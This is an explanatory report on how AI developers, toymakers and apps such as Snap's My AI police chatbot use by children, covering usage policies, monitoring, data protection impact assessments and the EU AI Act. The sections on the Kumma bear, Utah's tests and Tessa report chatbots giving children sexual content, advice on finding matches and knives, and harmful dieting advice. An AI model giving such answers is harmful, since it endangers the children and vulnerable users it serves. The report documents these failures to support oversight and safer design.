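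A developer may have good reason to leave children to companies that specialise in serving them, because a chatbot that talks about anything to anyone is harder to make safe for a child. A tutoring company, for example, can confine its product to fractions, check ages with the school and have a teacher look at worrying messages. This arrangement protects children only if those companies add the protections. OpenAI shows no advertisements to teenagers in ChatGPT, according to its *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, but its usage policies do not stop an integrator from showing them to a 13-year-old.

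R.J. Cross, who led PIRG's research on AI toys, told NBC News that AI companies call their models unsuitable for children yet "are very hands-off about the question of safety" when toymakers use them (*Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*). Whether she is right depends on what developers do to find out who uses their customers' products.

### Questions at sign-up

OpenAI once reviewed its customers' products individually. The changelog for its usage policies shows that it introduced detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021 and reorganised them under the name "App Review" a year later. In October 2022, it stopped making companies wait for approval after submitting an application. On November 9, three weeks before releasing ChatGPT, it stopped requiring companies to register applications and said it would rely on automated and manual monitoring instead.

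OpenAI still reviews some customers in advance. Intermediaries, which give third parties direct access to its models, need its approval, and so do companies that want to use the models for national security or law enforcement. A company does not need approval as an intermediary merely because its application uses a model to power its features. OpenAI could presumably add products for children to the uses it reviews, though this would require more staff and cause delays.

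A question at sign-up reveals only what the customer knows and is willing to disclose. It would identify the homework company, which has no reason to hide its pupils' ages, but not a toymaker that lies or a general chat app that becomes popular with 12-year-olds a year later. A false answer still gives the developer a clear reason to suspend the customer. Honest answers help only if the developer acts on them, for example by asking for test results or watching the account more closely.

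### Automated monitoring

After sign-up, developers rely on software that checks traffic for violations. Google logs paid API customers' prompts and answers for a limited time for this purpose. According to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, staff may read flagged prompts on the cloud platform and ask the customer to explain them, but customers can ask to opt out of the logging. Anthropic also monitors API use and can respond to violations with measures ranging from a warning to termination.

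Enforcement works best when the content is forbidden whoever the user is. Known images of child sexual abuse are the clearest example, because software can compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Much of Anthropic's practical child-safety advice to integrators concerns this kind of detection and the duty to report what it finds. Fingerprint matching is of little use for a homework companion that handles only text.

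Monitoring is much weaker when a rule depends on the user's age. Anthropic forbids sexually explicit content for everyone, so its software can flag an explicit roleplay without knowing the user's age. OpenAI's usage policies have no general ban on sexual content between adults but forbid exposing minors to it, so the same transcript may be permitted in one product and a serious violation in another. Under either company's policy, a monitor with access only to the text has nothing to flag when a model tells a child where to find matches, because the same advice is harmless for nearly every adult.

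The system prompt is often the best clue to a user's age. An integrator that builds a toy has good reason to tell the model that it is talking to a small child. A developer could search system prompts for words such as "teddy bear", "pupils" or "ages 3 and up" and apply its rules for minors to the accounts that use them. The search would miss integrators that never mention children in their prompts, and those integrators may well have thought least about children.

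Enforcement based on violation rates can also overlook children. Anthropic's guidelines provide for intervention when an organisation has a high violation rate, but on a support line that few children use, violations involving them would barely raise that rate. A cold or discouraging answer to an unhappy pupil would not count as a violation at all.

### Complaints and suspension

Parents know how old their children are, so their complaints can give a developer information that its software lacks. But to complain to the developer, a parent needs to know which company made the model. When Anthropic first opened its models to products for minors, it required the companies making those products to disclose which of its technologies they used, according to Global Village Space. It now requires them to tell users that they are talking to AI, but states that the companies need not name Anthropic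 or Claude. A parent who finds a disturbing conversation on a toy can complain to the toymaker, but may not know that the model's developer could cut off the toymaker's access to the model.

Consumer groups and journalists are better equipped to find out, but OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it. OpenAI may mean attacks on its systems, and it separately allows model evaluation and benchmarking. Still, a charity that wanted to build a test toy on OpenAI's platform would have reason to ask a lawyer first.

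Suspension is the developer's strongest sanction, and it can be imposed quickly. OpenAI may suspend an API customer that violates its policies, but it agrees to make reasonable efforts to give notice first. It also agrees to help restore access promptly once it has verified that the customer has fixed the problem, though the agreement doesn't specify what evidence it needs. If the problem comes from one user's account, OpenAI can first ask the customer to close that account.

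Suspending a product does not detect violations, and it affects every user. For a toy, the loss is usually small. But if a developer abruptly cut off a companion device that an isolated older man talks to every evening, the loss could harm him.

### The Kumma bear

In autumn 2025, the U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested four toys with AI chatbots for its annual report on dangerous toys, *Trouble in Toyland* (2025). Some discussed sexually explicit topics in depth and gave advice on where a child could find matches or knives. The worst publicity went to FoloToy's bear Kumma, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Moneywise.

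Kumma, an AI teddy bear, told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, according to *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*, a summary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Futurism reports that it also gave detailed instructions for lighting a fire and talked at length about sexual fetishes, including teacher-student roleplay. OpenAI's rules on minors clearly cover the sexual conversations. The advice about household objects is less obviously a violation when read out of context, because ordinary adults might also ask where people usually keep matches.

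OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had published its findings. NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported on November 20 that the suspension had happened earlier that week. For three years, OpenAI had not required companies to register their applications. Its monitoring may have flagged some of the bear's conversations, but it had not led OpenAI to cut off the toymaker. The suspension depended on PIRG having the money to buy the toys, the patience to talk to them at length, and enough public attention to get a quick response.

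FoloToy took the bear off sale, audited it and brought it back with a newer OpenAI model in less than two weeks. The repair could still have been good, since a toymaker can add a filter and rewrite a system prompt in a few days, and a newer model may refuse things that an older one did not. But a few days leave little time to find out how the altered bear behaves in long conversations with small children, and FoloToy was checking its own work.

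A suspension also cuts off access only to the models of the developer that imposes it. A toymaker in FoloToy's position can sign up with another developer, who would learn of the earlier trouble only through the news. If the toymaker switches models, the earlier tests no longer apply to the toy on sale, and someone has to test it again. PIRG has recommended that companies let outside researchers test such products before release, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Developers could make such testing a condition of access for toymakers, regardless of what toy safety law requires of the manufacturer.

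The affair may have influenced companies that had not yet launched AI toys. NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* noted that Mattel had recently partnered with OpenAI. After an outcry from child safety advocates, Mattel said it would delay its plans for AI toys, according to The National (2025). No usage policy required the delay. Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged Mattel to make it permanent.

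### PIRG's test of the sign-up process

In March 2026, PIRG published *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, a study of the stage before a toy is built. Its researchers looked at which models toy companies claimed to use and tried to open developer accounts themselves.

Da Costa's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports more than 20 toys said to run on OpenAI's models, and others linked to Google's Gemini. These figures rest on what toy companies say about their own products. A seller may mention ChatGPT because parents recognise the name, or may have changed models since writing the advertisement. The count is therefore decent evidence that toymakers want to be associated with these models, but weaker evidence of how many have OpenAI accounts.

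*Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (NBC News, 2026) reports that when PIRG tested developers' sign-up processes, only Anthropic asked whether PIRG would build a product for minors, and that the other developers did "no substantive vetting" on this point.

PIRG then built a chatbot that behaved like a teddy bear for children on the platforms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, taking less than 15 minutes on each. OpenAI and Anthropic allow products for minors, so building the bear did not in itself break their rules, but the test shows that an integrator can reach a working product before either company has checked for safeguards. Google has the strictest rule of the three, as its terms now forbid using this API for a children's toy, yet it did nothing at sign-up to enforce that rule and did not ask the one question that would have revealed PIRG's plan.

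Anthropic's question did not stop PIRG from building the bear either, and under Anthropic's policy there was no reason it should have. The answers could be valuable later if Anthropic uses them to choose which organisations to audit. PIRG's experiment could not show whether Anthropic does this, because a prototype that only researchers use gives a developer little to audit. For the same reason, the experiment did not test monitoring. OpenAI or Google might have noticed a bear with 10,000 young owners, though Kumma's history gives limited grounds for confidence that they would.

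OpenAI's statement to NBC News and its earlier reply, in December, to questions about AI toys both began with the words "Minors deserve strong". The December reply also said that OpenAI has strict policies which developers must follow. That is true, but PIRG's complaint was about how OpenAI finds out whether developers follow them.

The political response targeted toymakers. On March 12, US senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Mattel and other toy companies were marketing age-inappropriate AI toys unfairly and deceptively (Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children*, 2026). Their letter cited OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13. A developer's age warning can therefore be used as evidence against its customers, even though the developer's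 contract allows them to build for younger children.

### When the weights are public

All these means of enforcement depend on the developer's control of the API, so none of them works against a toymaker that runs an open-weight model on its own servers. The developer can then rely only on the licence, which sets the conditions for copying and using the weights.

A developer can write the same bans into a licence as into a usage policy, and a careful company with lawyers will probably obey them. Enforcing them against anyone else is slow. The developer has to discover that a toy contains its model, which may be an altered copy under another name. It then has to bring a legal claim, perhaps in another country, while the toy stays on sale. Some developers give up this option by choosing an open source licence, which under the usual definition cannot restrict what people use the work for.

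OpenAI's service terms apply its usual restrictions to software that customers install on their own machines, and require customers to delete the software when the agreement ends. But if a component comes with an open-source licence that grants wider rights, those rights override some of OpenAI's terms for that component.

A contract can still affect some open models through the data used to train them. OpenAI forbids its customers to use its models' answers to train models intended as substitutes for its own. It says such training can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards, though it also has an obvious commercial interest in the rule. The homework company might breach the rule by training a replacement on thousands of explanations of fractions collected from an OpenAI model. A competitor that had never accepted OpenAI's terms would not be bound by them.

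Developers can also offer help where they cannot impose conditions. OpenAI designed its six teen safety policies for use with an open-weight safety model and published them so that others could translate and extend them. The group everyone.ai added a policy on exclusivity and overreliance, two risks that matter for a toy that presents itself as a child's best friend. An integrator can run the policies and the safety model without sending any messages to OpenAI, but it can just as easily run the main model with no filter.

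If FoloToy had run its Kumma toy on an open model on its own servers, PIRG could have published the same findings, but OpenAI would have had no account to suspend. Other companies may still be able to intervene when a product uses an open model. A cloud host can cut off a customer that runs the model on its machines, and a shop can stop selling a toy.

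## The risk assessment owed by the company that builds the product

In the UK and the EU, data protection law applies even to a toymaker that isn't bound by any AI developer's usage policy. The "controller", the company that decides why and how to use personal data, must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing the data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. When a chatbot is part of a product, the controller is normally the integrator, the company that built the chatbot into the product.

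European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2017 that list nine signs of high risk, any two of which are usually enough to require a DPIA. Two of the signs are innovative technology and data about vulnerable people, including children, patients, older people and people with mental illness. The homework company therefore almost certainly owes a DPIA, as would a company that sells a talking companion to people with dementia. The largest platforms owe a separate risk assessment under the EU's Digital Services Act.

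### What a DPIA must contain

Article 35(7) of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, lists four parts that the risk assessment must include. The EU's GDPR lists the same four, so they also apply to the homework company.

| Article 35(7) requires | What the homework company might write |
|---|---|
| A systematic description of the processing and its purposes | Which messages go to the developer, with what information about the pupil, and how long each company keeps them |
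| An assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate | Whether the model needs the whole conversation, and whether an age band would do instead of a year of birth |
| An assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms | An unhappy pupil gets a harmful answer, or tells the companion a family secret that the company then stores |
| The measures that will address those risks | A distress filter, an alert to an adult, early deletion of messages |

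The third part covers more than privacy. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains in its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) that "rights and freedoms" means those in the European Convention on Human Rights, and that a company must consider any harm its processing may cause. A DPIA should therefore cover the risk of a cruel or dangerous answer to a child, even if no data leaks.

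Article 36 also requires the company to consult the regulator before starting if the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller". Read literally, this covers any product that would be dangerous without its safeguards, which probably includes most chatbots for children. In practice, the Commissioner looks at the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place, which the company estimates itself. If the homework company rates the risk to unhappy pupils as high but its distress filter as effective, it can record a medium residual risk and launch without telling the regulator.

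### Snap launches My AI

My AI, the chatbot in Snap's messaging app Snapchat, runs on OpenAI's GPT technology, which Snap accesses through the API. The Commissioner investigated how Snap had assessed the chatbot's risks, and his decision describes an integrator's internal paperwork in unusual detail.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Snap starts to consider a generative AI feature |
| 24 February 2023 | Snap completes its first DPIA |
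| 27 February 2023 | My AI launches for subscribers to Snapchat+, the paid version of the app |
| 13 April 2023 | Second DPIA |
| 19 April 2023 | All UK users get My AI |
| 19 and 26 May 2023 | Third and fourth DPIAs |
| 6 October 2023 | The Commissioner issues a preliminary enforcement notice |
| 22 November 2023 | Fifth DPIA |
| 21 May 2024 | The Commissioner closes the case |

Snap asked the regulator for a meeting in March 2023 and put My AI on the draft agenda, but the meeting took place the day after all UK users had received the chatbot. When the regulator then asked to see the DPIA, Snap called it a "live document" and declined to share it at that stage, so the regulator had to demand it formally. Companies do not normally file their DPIAs with anyone, so a regulator may not know how good one is until it investigates.

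Teenagers were a large part of the early audience. According to figures Snap gave the ICO, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 35.5% of My AI's average daily UK users between 1 March and 18 April 2023, and about 13% of monthly users in April, the month of the full launch. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a daily average gives more weight to frequent users, but much of the difference probably comes from the change of audience at the full launch. Teenagers were about 25.5% of Snapchat+'s daily users in March 2023, compared with 14.5% of all daily UK users of Snapchat in figures from May 2024.

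These shares also suggest that My AI appealed especially to teenagers. On a given day, a teenage subscriber was about 1.6 times as likely as an adult subscriber to use the chatbot. This figure is the ratio of teenagers to adults among My AI's users divided by the same ratio among subscribers, or (35.5/64.5) ÷ (25.5/74.5). Snap sometimes releases features to subscribers first to see how its most engaged users receive them. With My AI, this meant testing a new kind of product on a group with an unusually high proportion of minors.

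The true proportion may have been higher still. Snap's *2025 Annual Report* warns that its age data may be wrong because users report their own dates of birth. A 12-year-old who claims to be 18 would count as an adult.

### What Snap sent to OpenAI

When someone writes to My AI, Snap sends OpenAI the message, some earlier messages, the user's city if the user has shared a location, and Snap's instructions for the chatbot. It also sends an age band, which shows whether the user is between 13 and 17. This gives OpenAI information about age that developers often lack, although the band doesn't distinguish a 13-year-old from a 17-year-old.

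Snap controls several other safeguards. It checks OpenAI's answer against a list of terms and shows an error message if it finds one. If a user's message contains certain terms, Snap shows vetted information and self-help resources. Snap also scans the pictures users send. If a message suggests that the user might want to buy something, Snap shares it with Microsoft, which supplies an advertisement to go in the answer.

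The Commissioner concluded that Snap Inc. was the "sole controller" of this data. The question was whether Snap's UK subsidiary, Snap Group Limited, was also a controller, so the conclusion was not a ruling that OpenAI had no share in the responsibility. The ICO describes OpenAI and Microsoft as Snap's "processors", companies that handle data on a controller's behalf, and gives no separate reasoning about whether OpenAI might be a controller for any purpose of its own.

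The label matters because only a controller must carry out a DPIA. Under Article 28, a processor's contract must require it to help the controller with the assessment, taking into account the information available to the processor. Snap could therefore ask OpenAI for help, but OpenAI was a processor on the Commissioner's description, so it did not itself have to assess the risk to Snapchat's teenage users.

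### Four versions that "accepted" a high risk

In each of its first four DPIAs, Snap wrote that the risks of My AI would be "compounded" for users aged 13 to 17. It rated harm to them as probable, its severity as significant and the overall risk as high. In the section on reducing risks, it rated the remaining risk to teenagers as high and marked the outcome as "accepted". Going by these documents, Snap should have consulted the Commissioner before it launched My AI, but it did not.

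Snap replied that the rating was a mistake. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that Snap had concluded, in meetings from 22 to 24 February 2023, that the risk to child users was medium. According to the executive, someone recorded this incorrectly in the first DPIA, and the team copied the error into the next three without noticing. The Commissioner noted some inconsistency between this account and Snap's description of its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous", but accepted the explanation and concluded that Snap had not broken Article 36.

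The explanation is believable, because people do copy errors from one version of a form to the next. But the Commissioner had also provisionally found that the first two versions contained no safeguards specifically for teenagers, so it is hard to see what had reduced the risk to medium. If it was a mistake, it was in the line about the users most at risk, and nobody at Snap corrected it for months, even when the company extended the chatbot to everyone.

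The documents also stopped matching the product. When users first opened My AI, a notice told them not to share confidential or sensitive information, and the first three DPIAs listed this notice as a safeguard. Snap later moved the warning to a support page and did not explain the move in those DPIAs, although the ICO had evidence that users were sharing sensitive data with the chatbot.

### Why the fifth version passed

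Under the preliminary notice, Snap could have been required to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until the Commissioner approved a new DPIA, which would in effect have switched the chatbot off. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK in May 2023, according to *ICO issues enforcement notice to Snap Inc over AI chatbot failings*, Finextra's repost of the regulator's press release. The notice was only provisional, although the headline reads "enforcement notice". Snap produced its fifth DPIA less than seven weeks later.

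The earlier versions gave one-word ratings in a table without reasons. In the fifth, Snap described step by step what it, OpenAI and Microsoft did with the data. It identified seven risks, including that teenagers might rely on My AI for emotional support and become isolated. For each risk, it explained how likely and severe the harm was, what its safeguards would do, what risk would remain, and which alternatives it had rejected. It also assessed the chatbot separately for 13- to 17-year-olds against the 15 principles of the UK's children's code for online services.

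Snap now listed measures for teenagers as well. It would use the lower of a user's stated and inferred ages, and tell the model to answer accordingly on subjects such as alcohol. A revised notice would advise teenagers to speak to an adult if they were unsure about an answer. Parents could see whether their child was using My AI and, by February 2024, could turn it off. The investigation therefore probably helped users as well as improving Snap's documentation.

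### What the Commissioner did not decide

The Commissioner judged whether Snap had adequately assessed My AI's risks, not whether My AI was safe. For example, Snap had considered whether people would tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, and concluded that they would "if anything" be more tentative. Many readers will doubt that about a product Snap described in its documents as an "AI best friend". The Commissioner made no finding on whether the conclusion was reasonable, and warned that his decision was not an endorsement of it.

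This approach follows from the law. The ICO cites a 2019 High Court judgment that requires a company to "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry". The company fails this test if its own approach is demonstrably false or clearly lacking. A regulator applying the test can reject an assessment that gives no reasons, but will find it much harder to reject one whose reasons are merely optimistic.

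The decision also reports no test of how My AI answered teenagers. Snap's main safeguard against age-inappropriate answers was to give the model the user's age band with an instruction, which works only if the model follows the instruction. The decision does not discuss a separate assessment for other groups, such as adults with mental illness or children under 13, who may use Snapchat even though its rules exclude them.

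The Commissioner found that Snap complied as of 22 November 2023, when My AI had been available for nearly nine months. He made no final finding that the earlier DPIAs had broken the law, and he imposed no fine or order. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told other companies to deal with such risks before bringing products to market.

### My AI before the US authorities

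US federal law had no general equivalent of the DPIA when Snap launched My AI. US authorities have relied mostly on consumer protection law, so they have focused on how the chatbot behaved and what Snap had promised.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted first, announcing on 16 January 2025 in its *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) that it had referred a complaint about My AI's alleged harm to young users to the Justice Department. The investigation grew out of a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement. The complaint is not public, and two commissioners opposed the referral, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025). Snap replied that the FTC "lacks concrete evidence" and that My AI has rigorous safety and privacy processes, according to Reuters' *US FTC refers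 complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025).

The referral seems to have had no result so far. In August 2025, Snap told investors that My AI was still under scrutiny and that the FTC had relied on inaccurate claims (Swift, 2025, *Snap warns of continued regulatory risk from US 'My AI' chatbot probe*). In May 2026, the FTC's page for the case still listed only the two statements from the day of the referral. The commission has also ordered seven companies, including Snap and OpenAI, to provide information for a study of how chatbots affect children, but the study is not an enforcement action.

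Utah sued Snap on 30 June 2025, partly over its chatbot, My AI. The state alleges that senior engineering managers at Snap called the quick launch "reckless" and that Snap tested the chatbot for an unusually short time, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *How Snapchat gets Utah kids hooked* (2025). Employees warned that it "can be tricked into saying just about anything", according to the state's news release in Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah's Snapchat lawsuit unredacted, exposing "reckless" AI rollout*. No court has ruled on these claims. But Snap told the British regulator that it began to consider the feature in January 2023, which left at most about eight weeks before the first launch.

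Utah also tested the chatbot, a step the Commissioner's decision does not describe. Officials opened accounts registered to minors and found that My AI would keep talking to a user who disclosed being under 13. It advised a supposed 15-year-old girl on how to flirt with her Spanish teacher, and suggested that she ask him to meet her outside school. These are selected examples from one side of a lawsuit, so they don't show how often My AI answered this way, but they do show that anyone with an account could have looked for such answers. Snap has called the suit an attempt to get round a court ruling that blocked a Utah social media law.

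On 5 November 2026, West Virginia sued too. Its attorney general, J.B. McCuskey, said that Snap had "rushed to launch" My AI without adequate testing, according to The Intelligencer's *W.Va. Sues Snapchat Over Child Safety Deceptions* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026), the state also objects to the trial on subscribers because they included thousands of teenagers. It further alleges that children's conversations went to OpenAI even though Snap's privacy policy ruled out sharing private communications with service providers. Snap's fifth DPIA describes this data flow in detail, but a DPIA is written for the company and its regulator, and parents do not normally see it.

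### Tessa: a tested chatbot that changed

Snap did a proper risk assessment only after launch. Researchers had carefully tested Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, on people at risk, but it went wrong after its vendor changed it.

Tessa originally chose its replies from messages that experts had written. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis and her colleagues tested it in a randomised trial, published in 2022, with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder who did not already have one. Half used Tessa and the others went on a waiting list. After three and six months, the women who had used Tessa worried less about their weight and shape than the others. The effect was small, but few chatbots at the time had evidence this good.

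The US National Eating Disorders Association offered the chatbot Tessa on its website. In May 2023, when the association was about to close its telephone helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell published Tessa's advice that she weigh herself weekly and eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Such advice is common in weight-loss programmes but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The association took Tessa down within days.

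NPR reported that Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had added generative AI to it in an upgrade. The association said it had not known about the change or agreed to it, while Cass said its contract allowed the change. Either way, Tessa could now write sentences that no expert had approved, and the association was still relying on results from a trial of the earlier version, which could not do this.

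The audience was different too. The trial covered women without an eating disorder, whereas an eating disorders charity's website attracts people who have one. Even the original Tessa would have needed a further test to show how well it worked for them.

### One system and one population

An assessment covers one system used by one population. The system includes the model, the system prompt, the filters and the product's features. In the earlier formula for a product's overall failure rate, a new audience changes each group's share of the conversations, and a new system changes each group's failure rate. Either change can make an old result useless, even if the original test was done correctly.

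Within a few months, Snap extended My AI from subscribers to everyone and, between the fourth and fifth DPIAs, let users send voice notes. FoloToy's bear came back on sale with a newer model than the one PIRG had tested.

Article 35(11) of the GDPR requires a company to review its DPIA, where necessary, at least when the risk changes. A company cannot tell whether a new model changes the risk until it has tested it. A newer model may be safer on average and still do worse with a particular group. The sensible course is to treat every change of model as a change in risk until tests suggest otherwise.

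When the developer releases a new version of the model, the homework company should repeat all its safety tests, with separate results for each age group and language, before any pupil uses it. If the company switches to another developer's model, it should also rewrite its description of the data, because a different company now receives the messages and may keep them for longer. Changing a sentence in the system prompt requires the same tests but probably not a new data protection impact assessment. If the company starts to admit 8-year-olds, it needs to add new test conversations, because nobody wrote the existing ones with 8-year-olds in mind.

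The company can make these repeats cheaper by keeping a fixed set of test conversations. Suppose it runs 1,000 of them on the old model and the new one, and the old model fails in 10 and the new one in 20. If the models were equally safe, two unrelated samples would differ by at least this much about 7% of the time. But because the conversations are the same, the company can compare the two models' results on each one. Suppose six conversations fail with both models, four only with the old one and 14 only with the new one. If the models were equally safe, the 18 conversations with different results would split at least this unevenly only about 3% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that the new model is worse, and the company can read the 14 new failures to see what they have in common.

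None of this helps if the company does not know that the model has changed. If a developer offers dated versions, an integrator can stay on one until the developer retires it. If a vendor sits in between, as Cass did with Tessa, the contract should require notice of changes and enough time to test them. The company cannot rely on the model's name to reveal a change, because one name may cover several versions, as with GPT-5.6.

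### What an integrator can test from outside

The homework company can test the finished companion without seeing inside the model, much as Utah tested My AI, by opening accounts with different ages and talking to it as a pupil would. Utah's officials had only the public app, but the company can also change the product between tests to learn which part causes the companion's behavior.

The company could begin with the message from the 12-year-old who calls herself stupid. It can send the message with and without her age in the system prompt, with the distress filter on and off, in her own language and in English, and at the start of a conversation and after 40 exchanges about fractions. It should send each version several times, since a model can answer the same message differently. If stating her age makes no difference to the answers, the age band is not protecting her, even if the company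 claimed in its DPIA that it would.

Testing the model and the filter separately can make the product look safer than it is. Suppose the model answers 4% of distressed messages badly and the filter catches 90% of distressed messages. The company might expect only 0.4% to get past both. But a vague or misspelt message may confuse both the model and the filter. If the filter catches only half of the messages that the model answers badly, 2% get through, five times as many as expected. A list of terms like Snap's is especially likely to miss these messages, because an unhappy child may not use any of the words on it. The company therefore needs to measure how often the whole product fails.

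The company also needs to test what happens after the filter catches something. Someone should trigger an alert on a Friday evening and find out whether an adult reads it before Monday. This test requires no knowledge of the model, and a developer could not run it for the company.

Tests with invented pupils will miss things that real pupils do. Article 35(9) of the GDPR requires companies to seek the views of the people affected, or their representatives, where appropriate. Teachers and parents could write test messages and judge the answers, and a child psychologist could decide in advance which messages call for help from an adult. After launch, trained staff could read a small random sample of conversations as well as the flagged ones, to find problems the filter misses. Reading children's messages puts their privacy at risk, so the company would have to include this review in the DPIA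 and remove names before staff see the messages.

A company that can test a model only from outside cannot determine why it fails or rule out failures on messages nobody tried. The company therefore has reason to keep the product close to what it has tested. If it has tested the companion only in Polish with 11- to 14-year-olds, it can refuse other birth years at sign-up and have the companion answer only in Polish until it has tested more.

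## How the EU AI Act divides duties between developer and integrator

The homework company can learn much by testing its companion from outside, but only the developer knows how it trained the model and what went wrong in its own tests. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers to pass on some of this knowledge. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, postponing many duties and rewriting the rules on sharing information.

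The Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The developer is the provider of the general model, and the homework company, which sells the companion under its own name, is the provider of an AI system. A school that uses the companion is a deployer. The Act covers anyone who places a general model on the EU market, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so American developers have the same duties as European ones.

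### What every developer must tell integrators

Article 53 requires the developer of a general model to write documentation for the companies that build on it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must provide it without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the form of inputs and outputs, the tools and instructions that integrators need, and the type and origin of the training and testing data. It should help integrators understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act.

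The Commission's list does not mention test results. A developer could supply everything on it without revealing how often the model gives a bad answer to a 12-year-old, or whether anyone tested it in Polish. The homework company could argue that it needs failure rates to understand a model's limitations, and the documentation's stated purpose gives that argument some support. But a developer has no results to share for a group it never tested the model with, and Article 53 does not require it to run such tests.

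The developer also keeps a more detailed file describing the model's architecture, training process and test data. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general models, can ask for this file, but the Act gives integrators no right to see it.

Developers of some open models are exempt from both kinds of documentation. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on usage. The exemption does not apply to the most capable models. A homework company that chooses a small open model may therefore have only the information the developer decided to publish.

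### Systemic risk and groups of users

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the Commission can designate other models. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

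Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document completed in July 2025. The Code lists four risks that signatories must always assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these is harm to a particular group of users. Manipulation comes closest, since a lonely child or a person with dementia may be easier to manipulate than most people, but the Code focuses on attempts to influence large populations or powerful decision-makers.

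Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. These could in principle include harm to a very large group of users. If a model encouraged eating disorders in millions of conversations with teenagers, its developer would find it hard to deny a risk to public health. The developer might still argue that the risk was not systemic, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also give dangerous advice about food. Harm to a few hundred people with dementia who get confusing answers from a companion device would almost certainly fall outside the definition. An integrator with a small or unusual audience should therefore not expect the developer's systemic risk assessment to cover it.

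The Code also divides responsibility for managing risk, but only among people within the developer's organisation, not between the developer and its customers. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

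### When changing a model makes the integrator its provider

An integrator that changes a model enough takes on some of the developer's duties. The Act doesn't define how much change is enough. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, an integrator normally becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

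Researchers often estimate the computing power used for training as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes. Suppose the homework company downloads a model with 100 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The company fine-tunes it with three passes through 5,000 explanations of fractions, each 500 tokens long.

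| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| One third of that | 9 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| The company's fine-tuning | 6 × 10¹¹ × 7.5 × 10⁶ | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

The company is below the threshold by a factor of about 670,000 and would need more than three billion explanations to cross it in the same way. Almost no integrator will become the provider of a model by this route, and the European Commission says it set the threshold high to spare companies the burden. If an integrator does cross it, its documentation only has to cover the change itself and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the integrator must also meet the duties in Article 55.

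Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can alter how a model talks to children, which is why the homework company does it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that fine-tuning can give a model different biases and risks, and that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must document a change below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original developer probably remains responsible, unless the integrator markets the model under its own name. But the Act does not require the integrator to tell the developer about the change. The developer could therefore be responsible for documenting a version of its model that it has never seen, and Orrick advises developers to require their customers by contract to report changes.

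### The homework companion, with and without grades

Most of the Act's duties to assess a finished product apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III lists its use. Annex III covers eight areas, including education. The classification usually depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

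The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these categories. The Commission published them in May and took comments until 23 July (European Commission, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). They are not binding, but they are fairly clear about the homework company's case.

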